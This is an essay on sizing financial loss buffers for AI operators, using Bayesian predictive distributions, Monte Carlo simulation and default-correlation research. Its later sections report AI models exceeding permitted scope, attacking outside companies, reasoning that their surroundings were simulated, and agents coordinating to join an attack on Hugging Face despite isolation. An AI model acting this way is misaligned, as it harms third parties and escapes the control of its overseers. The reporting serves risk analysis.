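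A power law can still have a finite average, as one with exponent 3 does. But Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of future consumption. In the utility functions that economists commonly use, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Its value rises exponentially as the logarithm falls, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the power-law decline, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

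Lognormal losses behave the same way. If the operator doesn't know the spread of the logarithms and uses the flat prior from Shevchenko's simulation, the predictive distribution of the logarithm has a power-law tail, so the expected loss in dollars is infinite, even after 4,003 losses.

One reply is to limit the harm, as Weitzman himself does by setting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. In his example, the floor is 1% of present consumption if he sets this value at about 100 times annual consumption per person, and 0.1% at 1,000 times. The expected harm is then finite, but it rises without limit as the assumed value rises, and nobody knows the right value. He accepts that the problem goes away when strong prior knowledge limits total damage, for example when a risk affects only a small part of someone's wealth.

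William Nordhaus, another climate economist, questions the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, society should pay this sum however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the millionth power. He finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

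Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to make expected utility infinite. In his simplified version, the density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and utility is proportional to −c^(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite when η is less than k + 2, so it is finite for k = 1.5 and η = 2.5 but infinite for k = 1 and η = 3.5. He examined two historical databases of collapses in consumption, and their tails did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply.

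His other objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing we can do would prevent the very worst outcomes, they may have no effect on which policy is best. For an AI operator, the question is whether a larger reserve or an extra control would change the outcome in extreme cases. A $2 billion reserve is little more useful than a $1 billion one against a $10 trillion loss, but a control that prevents the loss could be worth a great deal.

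Nordhaus suggests a test, illustrated by building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out a safe distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in a hundred years, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. The remaining tail hardly matters if the distance stops changing much, but it dominates the decision if the distance keeps growing. The average of the Pareto losses with an index of 0.7 fails this test because it roughly doubles each time the limit rises tenfold.

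In reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its details. Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in policy advice. This seems right, and it suggests different answers for financial reserves and for precautions. A company can't pay out more than its assets, so a financial reserve has a natural upper bound, but those assets don't limit the harm to other people. If an operator uses its own maximum loss to decide how many precautions to take, it ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for.

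### What AI incidents have cost so far

There is little evidence from AI itself. Trout and colleagues say the upper bound of incident severity appears to be rising. Their examples run from refund policies that chatbots made up in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. They attribute the trend to capabilities improving faster than reliability, and cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

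A rising maximum doesn't by itself show that individual incidents have become more dangerous, because the largest of many losses tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. The same report's incident index had grown about fourfold. Even if the distribution of losses had stayed the same, that growth would make the typical largest loss about four times as large with a tail index of 1. With exponential losses, the typical largest loss would rise by only 1.4 times the average loss. The operator needs a larger buffer in either case.

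The lawsuits also show how long it can take to learn the size of a loss. Until a court decides or the parties settle, the operator can count the incident but has no reliable figure for the loss. Severe losses may well take longest to resolve, in which case the completed cases would understate the average loss.

Deciding what belongs in the record matters even more for loss sizes than for counts. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a loss from developing AI, but it came from a legal dispute, not a malfunction. If the operator with three losses added one of that size to its record, its estimated tail index would fall from 1.0 to 0.32, a larger change than years of ordinary losses could cause.

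An operator can borrow a tail index from a related field, just as it can borrow an incident rate. For AI agents that damage computer systems, cyber losses are a reasonable source. If the operator gives a cyber tail index of 0.7 the same weight as thirty observed losses and combines it with its own three losses, the predictive 99.9% loss falls from $104 billion to about $4.3 billion. People can at least discuss a figure of that size, but nearly all of its information comes from cyber losses, and AI systems may fail in ways that those losses don't reflect.

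### Using scenarios for losses that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses disasters that are missing from loss records. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. A calculation from past losses covers only the first group. The paper proposes moving events from the third group into the second by pairing people who write detailed scenarios with insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

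Their model is an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions gave the amount of explosive, the wind speed and direction, and the contaminated area. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Nothing like it had happened, but an insurer could look up which of its customers were in the affected area.

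A similar exercise for an AI operator might produce these invented figures:

| Scenario | Loss | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| An agent corrupts a large client's records | $50 million | 1 in 200 |
| An agent shuts down a hospital group's computers | $400 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| An agent's attack spreads through widely used software | $5 billion | 1 in 50,000 |

Ignoring ordinary losses and years with two disasters, the 99.9% VaR is $50 million, because the two larger losses together have only a 0.052% chance per year. If the underwriters put the hospital scenario at 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 2,000, the VaR rises to $400 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, rises less sharply, from $324 million to $492 million, so it is the steadier measure for a buffer built from a handful of scenarios.

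The example shows how much the buffer depends on the probability of a loss, but no operator could tell 1 in 900 from 1 in 2,000 by experience. The terrorism exercise is a good precedent for estimating the size of a loss but not its probability, because it requires insurers to estimate only what the Atlanta bomb would cost them.

Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to work independently of the underwriters and to include enough causal detail to show what could prevent or reduce the harm. Detail can also lower an estimate, since underwriters may find that a frightening story requires several unlikely steps. It also helps operators choose controls. If they know how an agent could reach a hospital's computers, they can block that route, whatever its probability.

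Trout and colleagues describe a larger scenario in which a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. An underwriter who priced only the direct damage would miss most of the harm. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't eliminate deep ambiguity. The calculation leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and even a long list of scenarios doesn't show how many are missing.

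## Computing the buffer and testing whether it holds

After three incidents, an operator has a distribution for its incident rate and another for its average loss. To set an annual buffer, it needs the distribution of the year's total loss, and the simplest way to get that is to simulate the year many times. Multiplying the 16 incidents from the rate distribution by the 99.9% single loss from the loss distribution doesn't work. It gives 432 average losses because it assumes that every incident in a very bad year is also a one-in-a-thousand loss.

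### Simulating a year

Shevchenko sets out the procedure for banks' operational losses. For an AI operator, it runs as follows:

1. Draw an incident rate λ from its posterior distribution.
2. Draw the loss-size parameters from theirs. For exponential losses, the only one is the average loss θ.
3. Draw the number of incidents from a Poisson distribution with mean λ × m, where m is the exposure ahead.
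4. Draw a loss for each of those incidents, using the same θ every time, and add the losses up.
5. Record the total and return to step 1.
6. When there are enough simulated years, sort the totals and read off the 99.9% quantile. With 100,000 years, it is the 100th largest total.

Keeping λ and θ fixed at their best estimates in the first two steps gives the plug-in buffer instead.

Suppose the three past incidents cost $3 million in total, and the operator plans as much activity as it has had so far. Under the Jeffreys prior, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape 3.5. Under the scale-invariant prior, the average loss is $3 million divided by a gamma draw with shape 3. In Python, the whole calculation is short:

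```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
K = 10_000_000                           # simulated years
rate    = rng.gamma(3.5, 1.0, K)         # incidents per unit of exposure
average = 3.0 / rng.gamma(3.0, 1.0, K)   # average loss in $ million
count   = rng.poisson(rate * 1.0)        # exposure ahead is 1
total   = average * rng.gamma(count)     # sum of the year's losses
print(np.quantile(total, 0.999))         # about 88
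```

The line for the total works because the sum of n independent exponential losses, each with an average of 1, has a gamma distribution with shape n.

Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 runs. Even then, only about 100 simulated years lie beyond the true quantile, and chance moves that number by up to 20 either way. In this example, the estimate could fall between about $83 million and $96 million. Ten million runs bring it to within $1 million of the true value.

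For exponential losses, an exact calculation can also check the simulated buffer. If the operator has had n losses totaling S, the chance that k future losses total more than x equals the chance of at least n successes in k + n − 1 independent trials, each with success probability S/(S + x). Averaging these chances, weighted by the predictive probability of each k, gives the same buffer without simulation.

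An operator that records only losses above some threshold has to draw the rate and the loss parameters jointly, as Shevchenko does, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both. Insurance is easy to include if the policy has a limit per incident, since the operator subtracts the payout from each loss before adding up the losses. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* notes that a limit shared by several incidents is harder to include because the simulation has to track when each incident happens.

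### Where the increase comes from

The plug-in buffer is $14.6 million and the predictive buffer is $88.5 million, about six times as large. Fixing one input at its best estimate and drawing the other shows how much each contributes.

| Inputs drawn from their posteriors | 99.9% annual loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | $14.6 million |
| Incident rate only | $19.9 million |
| Average loss only | $70.2 million |
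| Both | $88.5 million |

Uncertainty about the rate alone adds $5.3 million, and uncertainty about the average loss alone adds $55.6 million. The remaining $13 million comes from the two combined, because a year with more incidents than expected costs much more if each incident is also larger than expected.

The imbalance is large even though the operator learns from the same three incidents in both cases. If the true rate is three times the estimate, the expected number of incidents triples, but random variation in the count grows more slowly. If the true average loss is three times the estimate, every loss triples, and so does the whole buffer. The scale-invariant prior also leaves a heavier tail than the Jeffreys prior. An operator with little time for research should therefore look for better evidence on loss sizes before refining its estimate of the incident rate.

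An operator that held only the plug-in buffer of $14.6 million would believe that losses exceed it in one year out of a thousand. Under the predictive distribution, the chance of a larger loss next year is 7.2%, or about one year in 14.

### One draw for the whole year

The simulation has to use one rate and one average loss throughout each simulated year. An easy mistake is to write a function that draws an average loss and then a loss, and to call it once for every incident. Each loss then has the correct predictive distribution on its own, but the year's total does not.

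If the average loss is $3 million instead of $1 million, it is $3 million for every incident that year. Redrawing the average for each incident wrongly lets high values offset low ones. In the worked case, this mistake cuts the buffer from $88 million to roughly $50 million. For a year with exactly ten incidents, it halves the standard deviation of the total loss, from $16.4 million to $8.2 million.

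The same mistake with the rate removes nearly all of the allowance for uncertainty. If the program draws a new rate for each of 141,006 runs, the draws average out and the count is practically Poisson with a mean of 3.5. The incident buffer falls from 16 to 11, which is what an operator would need if it knew the rate. Venter and Sahasrabuddhe note that this mistake can tempt an insurer to take on more business.

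### How often the buffer fails

An operator can't check a 99.9% buffer by waiting, because even a buffer with a 7% chance of failing each year would get through ten years without a failure 48% of the time. But the operator can use calculation to test the procedure that sets the buffer. We choose a true average loss, generate a past record from it, set the buffer from that record alone, generate the next loss, and check whether the buffer covers it. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which it does.

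Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, work this out for a single future loss. If losses are exponential and the plug-in buffer has a nominal confidence level p, the true chance of failure after n past losses is

[1 + (1/n) × ln(1/(1−p))]^(−n)

The formula does not use the true average loss, so the buffer is too small when the recorded losses happen to be small and too large when they happen to be large. These errors do not cancel, because a shortfall raises the chance of failure by more than an equal excess lowers it. The results below are for a nominal level of 99.9%, at which failures should occur 0.1% of the time.

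| Type of loss | 3 past losses | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or Pareto | 2.8% | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Lognormal | 8.0% | 1.04% | 0.42% | 0.14% |

Buffers fail more often when losses are lognormal because two parameters are unknown. The failure rate also depends on the estimation method. For the Weibull distribution, another common model of insurance losses, Gerrard and Tsanakas find a failure rate of 3.2% after ten losses with standard maximum likelihood and 1.3% with a method better suited to small samples.

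Loan portfolios show the same problem. Löffler (2003), in *The Effects of Estimation Error on Measures of Portfolio Credit Risk*, simulated realistic errors in default rates, recoveries and correlations, and found that losses estimated to have a 0.3% probability may really have a 1% probability. Dai and Shang (2008), in *The Effects of Estimation Error in Portfolio Credit Risk Modeling*, say his portfolios held either 50 loans or an infinite number, rated BBB or B. Löffler also found that estimation error distorts backtests, which compare a model's past forecasts with the losses that followed, so a bank may misjudge how strongly a run of breaches counts against its model. Predictive distributions corrected both problems.

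Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that the correction is exact for a wide class of distributions, including the exponential, Pareto, lognormal and Weibull. With the scale-invariant prior, the predictive buffer for an exponential loss fails exactly 0.1% of the time, whether the operator has three past losses or a hundred. The operator can therefore use the prior to get the right failure rate without believing that it describes anything real.

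The choice of prior still matters. A flat prior on the average loss would raise the buffer for one loss from 27 to 92 times the observed average and lower the failure rate to 0.003%. A prior that puts even more weight on small averages, with a density proportional to 1/θ², would raise the failure rate to 0.56%.

A buffer with correct coverage can also be too large to use. The Pareto and exponential rows are the same because the logarithm of a Pareto loss is exponential, and a loss exceeds its buffer exactly when the loss's logarithm exceeds the buffer's logarithm. For the operator with three Pareto losses, the prior that gives exact coverage is therefore the one that produced the $51 quadrillion buffer. The flat prior on the tail index, which produced a $104 billion buffer, corresponds to the case with a 0.56% exceedance rate. The $51 quadrillion buffer is so large because it has to provide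 99.9% coverage for every possible tail index after only three observations.

Regulators could instead keep the plug-in method and require a higher nominal confidence level. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculate that, after ten exponential losses, a firm would have to aim for 99.995% to achieve 99.9%. With only three losses, their formula gives a nominal failure rate of about one in 500 billion. They prefer the predictive distribution, partly because it lets a regulator set one confidence level for every firm without knowing each firm's data and loss model.

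### When exact coverage breaks down

The proof assumes that the operator knows which family of distributions its losses follow, that losses are continuous, and that past and future losses are independent and come from an unchanged process. When the buffer covers a year's total, Gerrard and Tsanakas also assume that the distribution of the number of losses is known. An AI operator has to estimate that distribution, so exact coverage for a single loss doesn't extend to the $88 million.

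We can calculate the buffer's coverage for the number of incidents at any true rate. The table shows how often the count exceeds a nominal 99.9% buffer, assuming equal exposure before and after the buffer is set.

| True incidents per unit of exposure | Plug-in buffer fails | Jeffreys buffer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | less than 0.001% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.08% |

Most of the plug-in failures at the lower rates come from operators that observed no incidents and so held no buffer. The Jeffreys buffer is larger than necessary in all three cases, partly because it has to be a whole number of incidents. At a true rate of 1, even an operator that observed no incidents holds enough to cover eight.

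Computing the full annual buffer requires at least one past loss. Among operators with a true rate of 3 and exponential losses, the predictive buffer fails slightly less than 0.1% of the time overall, but about 0.2% of the time for those that recorded one incident and 0.05% for those that recorded three. An operator that recorded few incidents by chance tends to hold too little, and can't tell that it was lucky. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016) similarly argue in *Parameter uncertainty and residual estimation risk* that the correction works across a market of insurers but can't ensure that each firm has enough.

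Their paper also measures the shortfall in money, as residual estimation risk. This is the risk measure applied to the future loss minus the estimated buffer, with both treated as random. For VaR, it is the fixed sum that every firm would have to add to its buffer to bring the failure rate down to the target. For a plug-in buffer against a single loss, estimated from three exponentially distributed losses, that sum is 3.3 times the true average loss.

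The operator doesn't know the true average, so Bignozzi and Tsanakas suggest estimating the shortfall by a parametric bootstrap, which treats the estimated parameters as true, simulates new records from them, and measures how far the buffer falls short in the simulations. In their examples, one such correction removes nearly all of the residual risk when there are 20 or more observations. It does much less for a very short record. After three losses, adding 3.3 times the observed average would reduce the failure rate only from 2.8% to 1.2%, while the predictive buffer's failure rate is 0.1%.

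Neither method corrects for a wrong choice of model. Bignozzi and Tsanakas generate heavy-tailed data and fit a normal distribution to them. After 50 observations, the shortfall is 10% of the required capital above the expected loss, and after 1,000 it is still 4.7%. When they fit the correct distribution family, the shortfall drops from 5.4% to 0.4% over the same range. In separate work on model uncertainty, they find that averaging over several candidate models removes only part of the error. The $88 million figure has the same weakness, because it assumes exponential losses and three losses are too few to confirm that.

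More data would help, and operators could get it by sharing their records. If two operators with three exponential losses each pool them, the failure rate of each one's plug-in buffer for its next loss falls from 2.8% to 1.0%. However, both buffers then rely on the same estimate, so they tend to fail together. The formula of Gerrard and Tsanakas gives a 0.08% chance that both fail, with or without pooling. In this case, pooling doesn't help an outside body that worries mainly about simultaneous failures, though it would if one record were much longer than the other.

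### Value-at-risk or expected shortfall

The $88.5 million is a VaR, and the matching expected shortfall is about $137 million. For the plug-in distribution, the two are much closer, with a VaR of $14.6 million and an expected shortfall of about $16 million. Uncertainty about the average loss therefore raises expected shortfall even more than VaR.

When expected shortfall is infinite, Bignozzi and Tsanakas average only the losses between two confidence levels. In the worked case, the average loss between the 99.9% and 99.99% levels is $118 million. This average is always finite, but it excludes the worst 0.01% of years, whose losses average about $305 million.

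VaR seems the better choice for setting a financial reserve from a short record, because it exists even when the average loss does not. Its failure rate is also easy to interpret, and an operator can test it by simulation. Expected shortfall is also worth reporting when it is finite, because it shows how far short the reserve could fall.

### Adding a margin on top

An operator could add a margin of conservatism, as banks do, by running the plug-in calculation with upper confidence bounds instead of its estimates of the incident rate and average loss.

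| Confidence level of each bound | 99.9% annual loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | $60 million |
| 95% | $88 million |
| 99% | $193 million |

In this example, the 95% bounds give almost exactly the predictive buffer, but this is a coincidence. The other rows show that the result depends strongly on the level chosen for the bounds.

A margin and a predictive distribution both allow for the same uncertainty, so an operator that applies both counts that uncertainty twice. If the operator first raises the average loss to its 95% upper bound, which is 3.7 times the observed average, and then runs the predictive calculation around the raised figure, the buffer becomes $325 million. Under the original predictive distribution, a loss that large occurs about once in 40,000 years.

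The predictive distribution covers uncertainty about the rate and the average loss, but not missing incidents, a wrong loss model or a change in the system. Adding a margin for one of those problems is justified if the operator names the problem and estimates its effect separately. The banks' 99.9% level already includes some allowance for estimation errors, which an operator that borrows it should take into account.

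### After another incident or a quiet year

When the next year ends, the operator adds the new exposure and any new losses to its record and repeats the calculation. Starting from three incidents and $3 million of losses in one year, the buffers for the following year would be:

| What happened in the second year | Plug-in | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents | $10.8 million | $53 million |
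| One incident costing $1 million | $12.2 million | $42 million |
| One incident costing $10 million | $40 million | $136 million |

In the middle row, a year with an ordinary incident lowers the predictive buffer more than a year without one does, even though the incident raises the estimated rate compared with a quiet year. This is because the incident also provides a fourth loss, and loss size was the larger source of uncertainty. A fourth loss of only $1 million makes a much higher average loss less plausible.

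An incident's effect on the buffer depends on the size of the loss. If the loss exceeds about $2 million, the buffer is higher than after a quiet year, and if it exceeds about $5.4 million, the buffer is higher than the original $88.5 million. A moderate incident can lower the buffer because the buffer depends on what the operator knows, and an incident adds to that knowledge. Nobody should therefore use changes in the buffer to reward or punish the team that runs the system.

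A $10 million loss should also make the operator question its model. After the first three losses, the predictive chance that the next one would reach that size was 1.2%. That is low enough to reconsider whether the exponential distribution understates the chance of large losses. Switching to a distribution with a heavier tail could raise the buffer by far more than the update does.

Prior information makes the estimated rate steadier. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* simulates a risk with a true rate of 0.6 events a year and estimates that rate using a prior with an average of 0.5. No events occur in the first four years, so the plug-in rate is zero, while the Bayesian estimate has fallen only to 0.32. After fourteen years and ten events, the plug-in rate is 0.71 and the Bayesian estimate is 0.64. An operator with a sensible prior would have kept a buffer through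 the quiet years and needed a smaller increase later.

A new control requires a different kind of update, because the old incidents happened without it. Shevchenko suggests either having an expert adjust the posterior and using it as the prior for later data, or revising the old data to what they would have been with the control in place. If a control is certain to prevent half of all incidents, the operator halves every possible rate, and the buffer falls from $88 million to $53 million. A quiet year reduces the buffer by the same amount, because it also halves the estimated rate and leaves the same uncertainty around it. If the control's effect is uncertain, the operator should draw it once per simulated year, along with the rate and the average loss.

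## When one cause produces many incidents

The simulation behind the $88.5 million buffer assumes conditional independence, as Vasicek's loan model does, meaning that incidents are unrelated once the year's rate is fixed. This assumption can fail if the model leaves out a condition that many units share, such as a faulty test environment that a company uses for hundreds of runs. Credit researchers call this kind of hidden condition frailty. The assumption can also fail if one incident causes others, for example when an agent finds a way around its restrictions and passes the method on, which credit researchers call contagion.

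### How the assumption fared for corporate defaults

*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) followed 2,770 US nonfinancial companies from 1979 to 2004, of which 495 defaulted. Each company's monthly default rate came from a model with four inputs. The two company-specific inputs were distance to default, which measures how far a company's assets exceed its debts, and the company's stock return over the past year. The other two were the three-month Treasury rate and the S&P 500's return over the past year.

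Defaults bunch together in recessions even if they are conditionally independent, so the test has to allow for changes in the four inputs. Das and colleagues did this by adding up the default rates of all surviving companies and dividing the 25 years into periods with the same expected number of defaults, for example eight. The periods are shorter when defaults are more likely. If the four inputs capture everything the companies have in common, the number of defaults per period follows a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of eight.

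The actual variance in the number of defaults across 58 periods was 14.9. Fisher's dispersion test adds up (X − c)²/c over all periods, where X is the number of defaults and c the expected number. The total was 107, compared with about 57 for Poisson counts. If defaults were conditionally independent, the probability of a total that high would be about 1 in 10,000. The test rejected conditional independence for all five period lengths tried. For all but the shortest, periods with many defaults also tended to follow one another.

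Das and colleagues estimated that the correlation left unexplained by the inputs was only 1% to 4%, but even a correlation this small can matter a great deal for a buffer. As a rough guide, consider Vasicek's formula for a very large portfolio of loans, each with a 1% probability of default. With no correlation, the 99.9th-percentile loss is 1% of the loans. It rises to 2.1% with a correlation of 1%, and to 4.1% with a correlation of 4%.

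Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, used nearly the same data and added a hidden factor that raises or lowers every company's default rate and drifts over time. They inferred its path from the defaults, since the factor is probably high when defaults keep exceeding what the visible inputs predict. The difference between the factor's lowest and highest points was enough to at least roughly double the average default rate. They then forecast how many of the 1,813 companies active in January 1998 would default within five years.

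| What the companies share beyond the visible inputs | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| The hidden factor's uncertain starting level | 204 |
| Its starting level and its later movements | 265 |
| The same, with uncertain parameters for the factor | 275 |

Each company's default probability is the same in the first three rows, so the increase from 150 to 265 comes entirely from defaults occurring together. 195 companies actually defaulted, which is practically impossible under the model in the first row. Parameter uncertainty adds only 10 defaults, but Duffie and colleagues had 25 years of data and allowed for uncertainty in just two parameters. For an AI operator with three incidents, parameter uncertainty is much larger, and a hidden factor would add to its effect.

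They also made a forecast for each year from 1980 to 2003. Without the hidden factor, defaults exceeded the forecast's 99.9th percentile in both 1990 and 2001, which should happen only once in a thousand years if the forecasts are correct. In 1994, defaults fell below the 1st percentile. With the factor, the outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the forecast distributions. Yet the factor barely improved predictions of which companies would default. A model can rank companies by risk well and still badly underestimate how many will default together. Similarly, a developer whose tests accurately predict how often a single agent misbehaves could still badly underestimate how many agents will misbehave together.

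Duffie and colleagues give US subprime mortgages as an example of a missing factor. Most loss models left out how honestly borrowers and brokers had documented the borrowers' finances. The documents turned out to be worse than lenders had assumed, and for many loans at once. Because many lenders left out this factor despite having every reason to include it, Duffie and colleagues recommend allowing for a missing factor even when nobody can name it.

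### Missing inputs or contagion

The test by Das and colleagues checks together whether defaults are conditionally independent and whether the model has the right inputs. Lando and Nielsen argue in *Correlation in corporate defaults* (2010) that the inputs were the problem. An extended version of their paper, in Nielsen's *Essays on Correlation Modelling* (2011), covers 2,557 US industrial companies with 370 defaults between 1982 and 2005. With the original four inputs, Lando and Nielsen also rejected the two assumptions together.

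They then replaced the Treasury rate with the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and added industrial production and three figures from each company's accounts: the value of its assets, the share of its debt due soon, and its quick ratio, which compares the assets it can easily sell with its short-term debts. With these inputs, the same tests no longer rejected conditional independence. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* changes the approach of Das and colleagues in another way and reaches the conclusion in its title.

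Passing the test doesn't rule out contagion, however, because the test can't detect contagion that works through the model's inputs. Suppose one company's default reduces the value of another company's assets, making the second company more likely to default. Asset value is an input, so the model also raises the second company's default rate, and the clock speeds up to match.

Lando and Nielsen therefore looked for contagion with a Hawkes process, a model in which each default can temporarily raise the rate of further defaults. They found no evidence of it. In the extended version, regressions showed that defaults had some effect on other companies' distance to default but none on their quick ratios.

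They also made contagion harder to find by leaving out defaults within the same corporate family that came less than a month apart. When the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt on June 21, 1970, it could stop paying fees to other railroads, but they still had to pay theirs. The Lehigh Valley railroad, in which Penn Central held a majority stake, failed three days later. Their data start in 1982, but the rule would have excluded this pair anyway. *Clustered Defaults* (Duan, 2009) cites a count of 24 rail companies that defaulted on the day Penn Central did. The standard model gives such simultaneous defaults a probability of zero.

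An AI operator that groups related runs into one incident removes contagion from its count in the same way. Grouping is still right, but the operator then has to include the harm from all the related runs in the size of the incident.

Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, tested and rejected a model of US corporate defaults with both visible inputs and a hidden factor. When they added contagion, where each default directly affects the health of other companies, no significant clustering remained unexplained. Schwenkler (2021), in *Discussion of "Exploring the sources of loan default clustering"*, writes that when forecasting new data, models without the hidden factor tend to understate the risk, while models without contagion give forecasts that are too spread out.

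This test is the most complete because it allows for all three explanations at once, and its result favors contagion. But the dispute shows that the answer depends heavily on the chosen inputs, even with hundreds of defaults over several decades. An operator with ten incidents cannot tell which explanation is right from their dates alone, but it can check directly whether they had a common cause, using its detailed logs of what each agent did.

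### One partner behind four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents arose in security tests that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. If ten partners had each built a tenth of the tests, the chance that four unrelated incidents would all involve the same partner would be one in a thousand. With two equal partners, it would be one in eight. Every prompt in these runs also stated that Claude had no internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack.

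Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was roughly 30%.

These rates and the July figure of about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs can all be right, because the July figure mostly reflects how rarely a run had both an open connection and a task that made the model likely to use it. Once a run has both, harm is likely. In one of the incidents, four separate runs of the same test attacked the same company. If those runs were independent, each with a 2 in 100,000 chance of attacking, the probability of all four attacking would be about 1 in 6 million trillion.

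The exact percentages may not carry over to real systems. In the simulation, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from these results. The high rates do fit Anthropic's reruns of the incident in which an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack.

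Anthropic also found two problems that recurred across the incidents, which involved four different models: biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It could not trace the biased reasoning to a single root cause in training. It found no sign that agents had coordinated, so the evidence suggests that the incidents arose from shared conditions rather than spreading from one agent to another.

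In another case, agents did lead each other to take part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Many users, few models

A single problem can also cause incidents at several companies. If the testing vendor Irregular is right that the breaches at four AI companies were part of the same issue, a pooled record of them contains far fewer independent events than it seems to.

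Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying model for over 80% of AI deployments. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a loss from a defect in its AI model. If the defects are unrelated, a buffer for 5 losses is enough in 99.9% of years. Now suppose three providers serve 27 clients each, the other 19 clients each use a different model, and a defect hits all of a provider's clients at once. The expected number of losses is still one a year, but the insurer now needs a buffer for 28 losses to be covered in 99.9% of years.

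Using several providers helps only if their models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Wrong answers to test questions are very different from damaging incidents, and AISI's tests suggest that failures are less widely shared, since two of the seven models tested accounted for all the unsanctioned behavior. An operator that runs two models as a safeguard should test how often both fail on the same task instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

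Insurers have begun to treat this concentration as a separate problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses insurers' public statements to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists independent losses among the conditions that make a risk insurable and identifies dependence on a few models as the clearest new limit on what private insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. An operator with such a policy is covered for isolated losses but must pay for correlated ones itself, so its buffer has to include them.

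### What bunching does to the buffer

Suppose an operator expects three harmful runs a year. They may occur one at a time, or a rare fault may cause many at once.

| Harmful runs per fault | Faults per year | Years with no harmful run | 99.9% number of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 37% | 15 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 74% | 30 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 97% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 0 |

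If the runs arrive ten at a time, the buffer triples even though the average is the same. In the last row, the fault is too rare to affect the VaR, but expected shortfall is still 3,000 runs.

Years without a harmful run also become much more common as the runs cluster. If harmful runs are independent, a year without any is fairly good evidence that the average rate is below three a year. If they arrive ten at a time, about three years in four have none even at a rate of three a year.

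An operator that has had three incidents has to decide how many separate events to count. If all three had the same cause, they count as one event, just as data on a thousand borrowers in one recession gives a bank little information about the next recession. With equal exposure ahead, the plug-in rate of one cause a year puts the 99.9th percentile at 5 causes. The predictive distribution under the Jeffreys prior puts it at 11, because it accounts for the uncertainty in a rate estimated from a single event. If every cause again produces three incidents, the predictive buffer is 33 incidents, compared with 16 when the operator treats the three incidents as unrelated.

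Often the operator won't be sure whether the three incidents shared a cause. It can then average the two predictive distributions, weighting each by the probability of that explanation. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a shared cause, the buffer is 30. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the buffer is 22, compared with 16 if it ignored that possibility.

Counting causes instead of incidents leaves the operator with only one loss, the total from its one known cause. That is far too little data for a usable 99.9% figure, so the operator needs other information about how large the next group of incidents could be. The number of runs that share a component is a good place to start, since a fault in that component can't directly affect more runs than use it.

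### Four ways to repair the model

The simplest fix is to count causes instead of incidents and to treat all the harm from one cause as a single loss. To do this, the operator needs to investigate each incident far enough to identify the underlying fault. The count may depend on how far back the investigation goes. Anthropic's record, for example, contains one cause if we treat the partner as the cause, and as many as four if each misconfiguration was a separate mistake.

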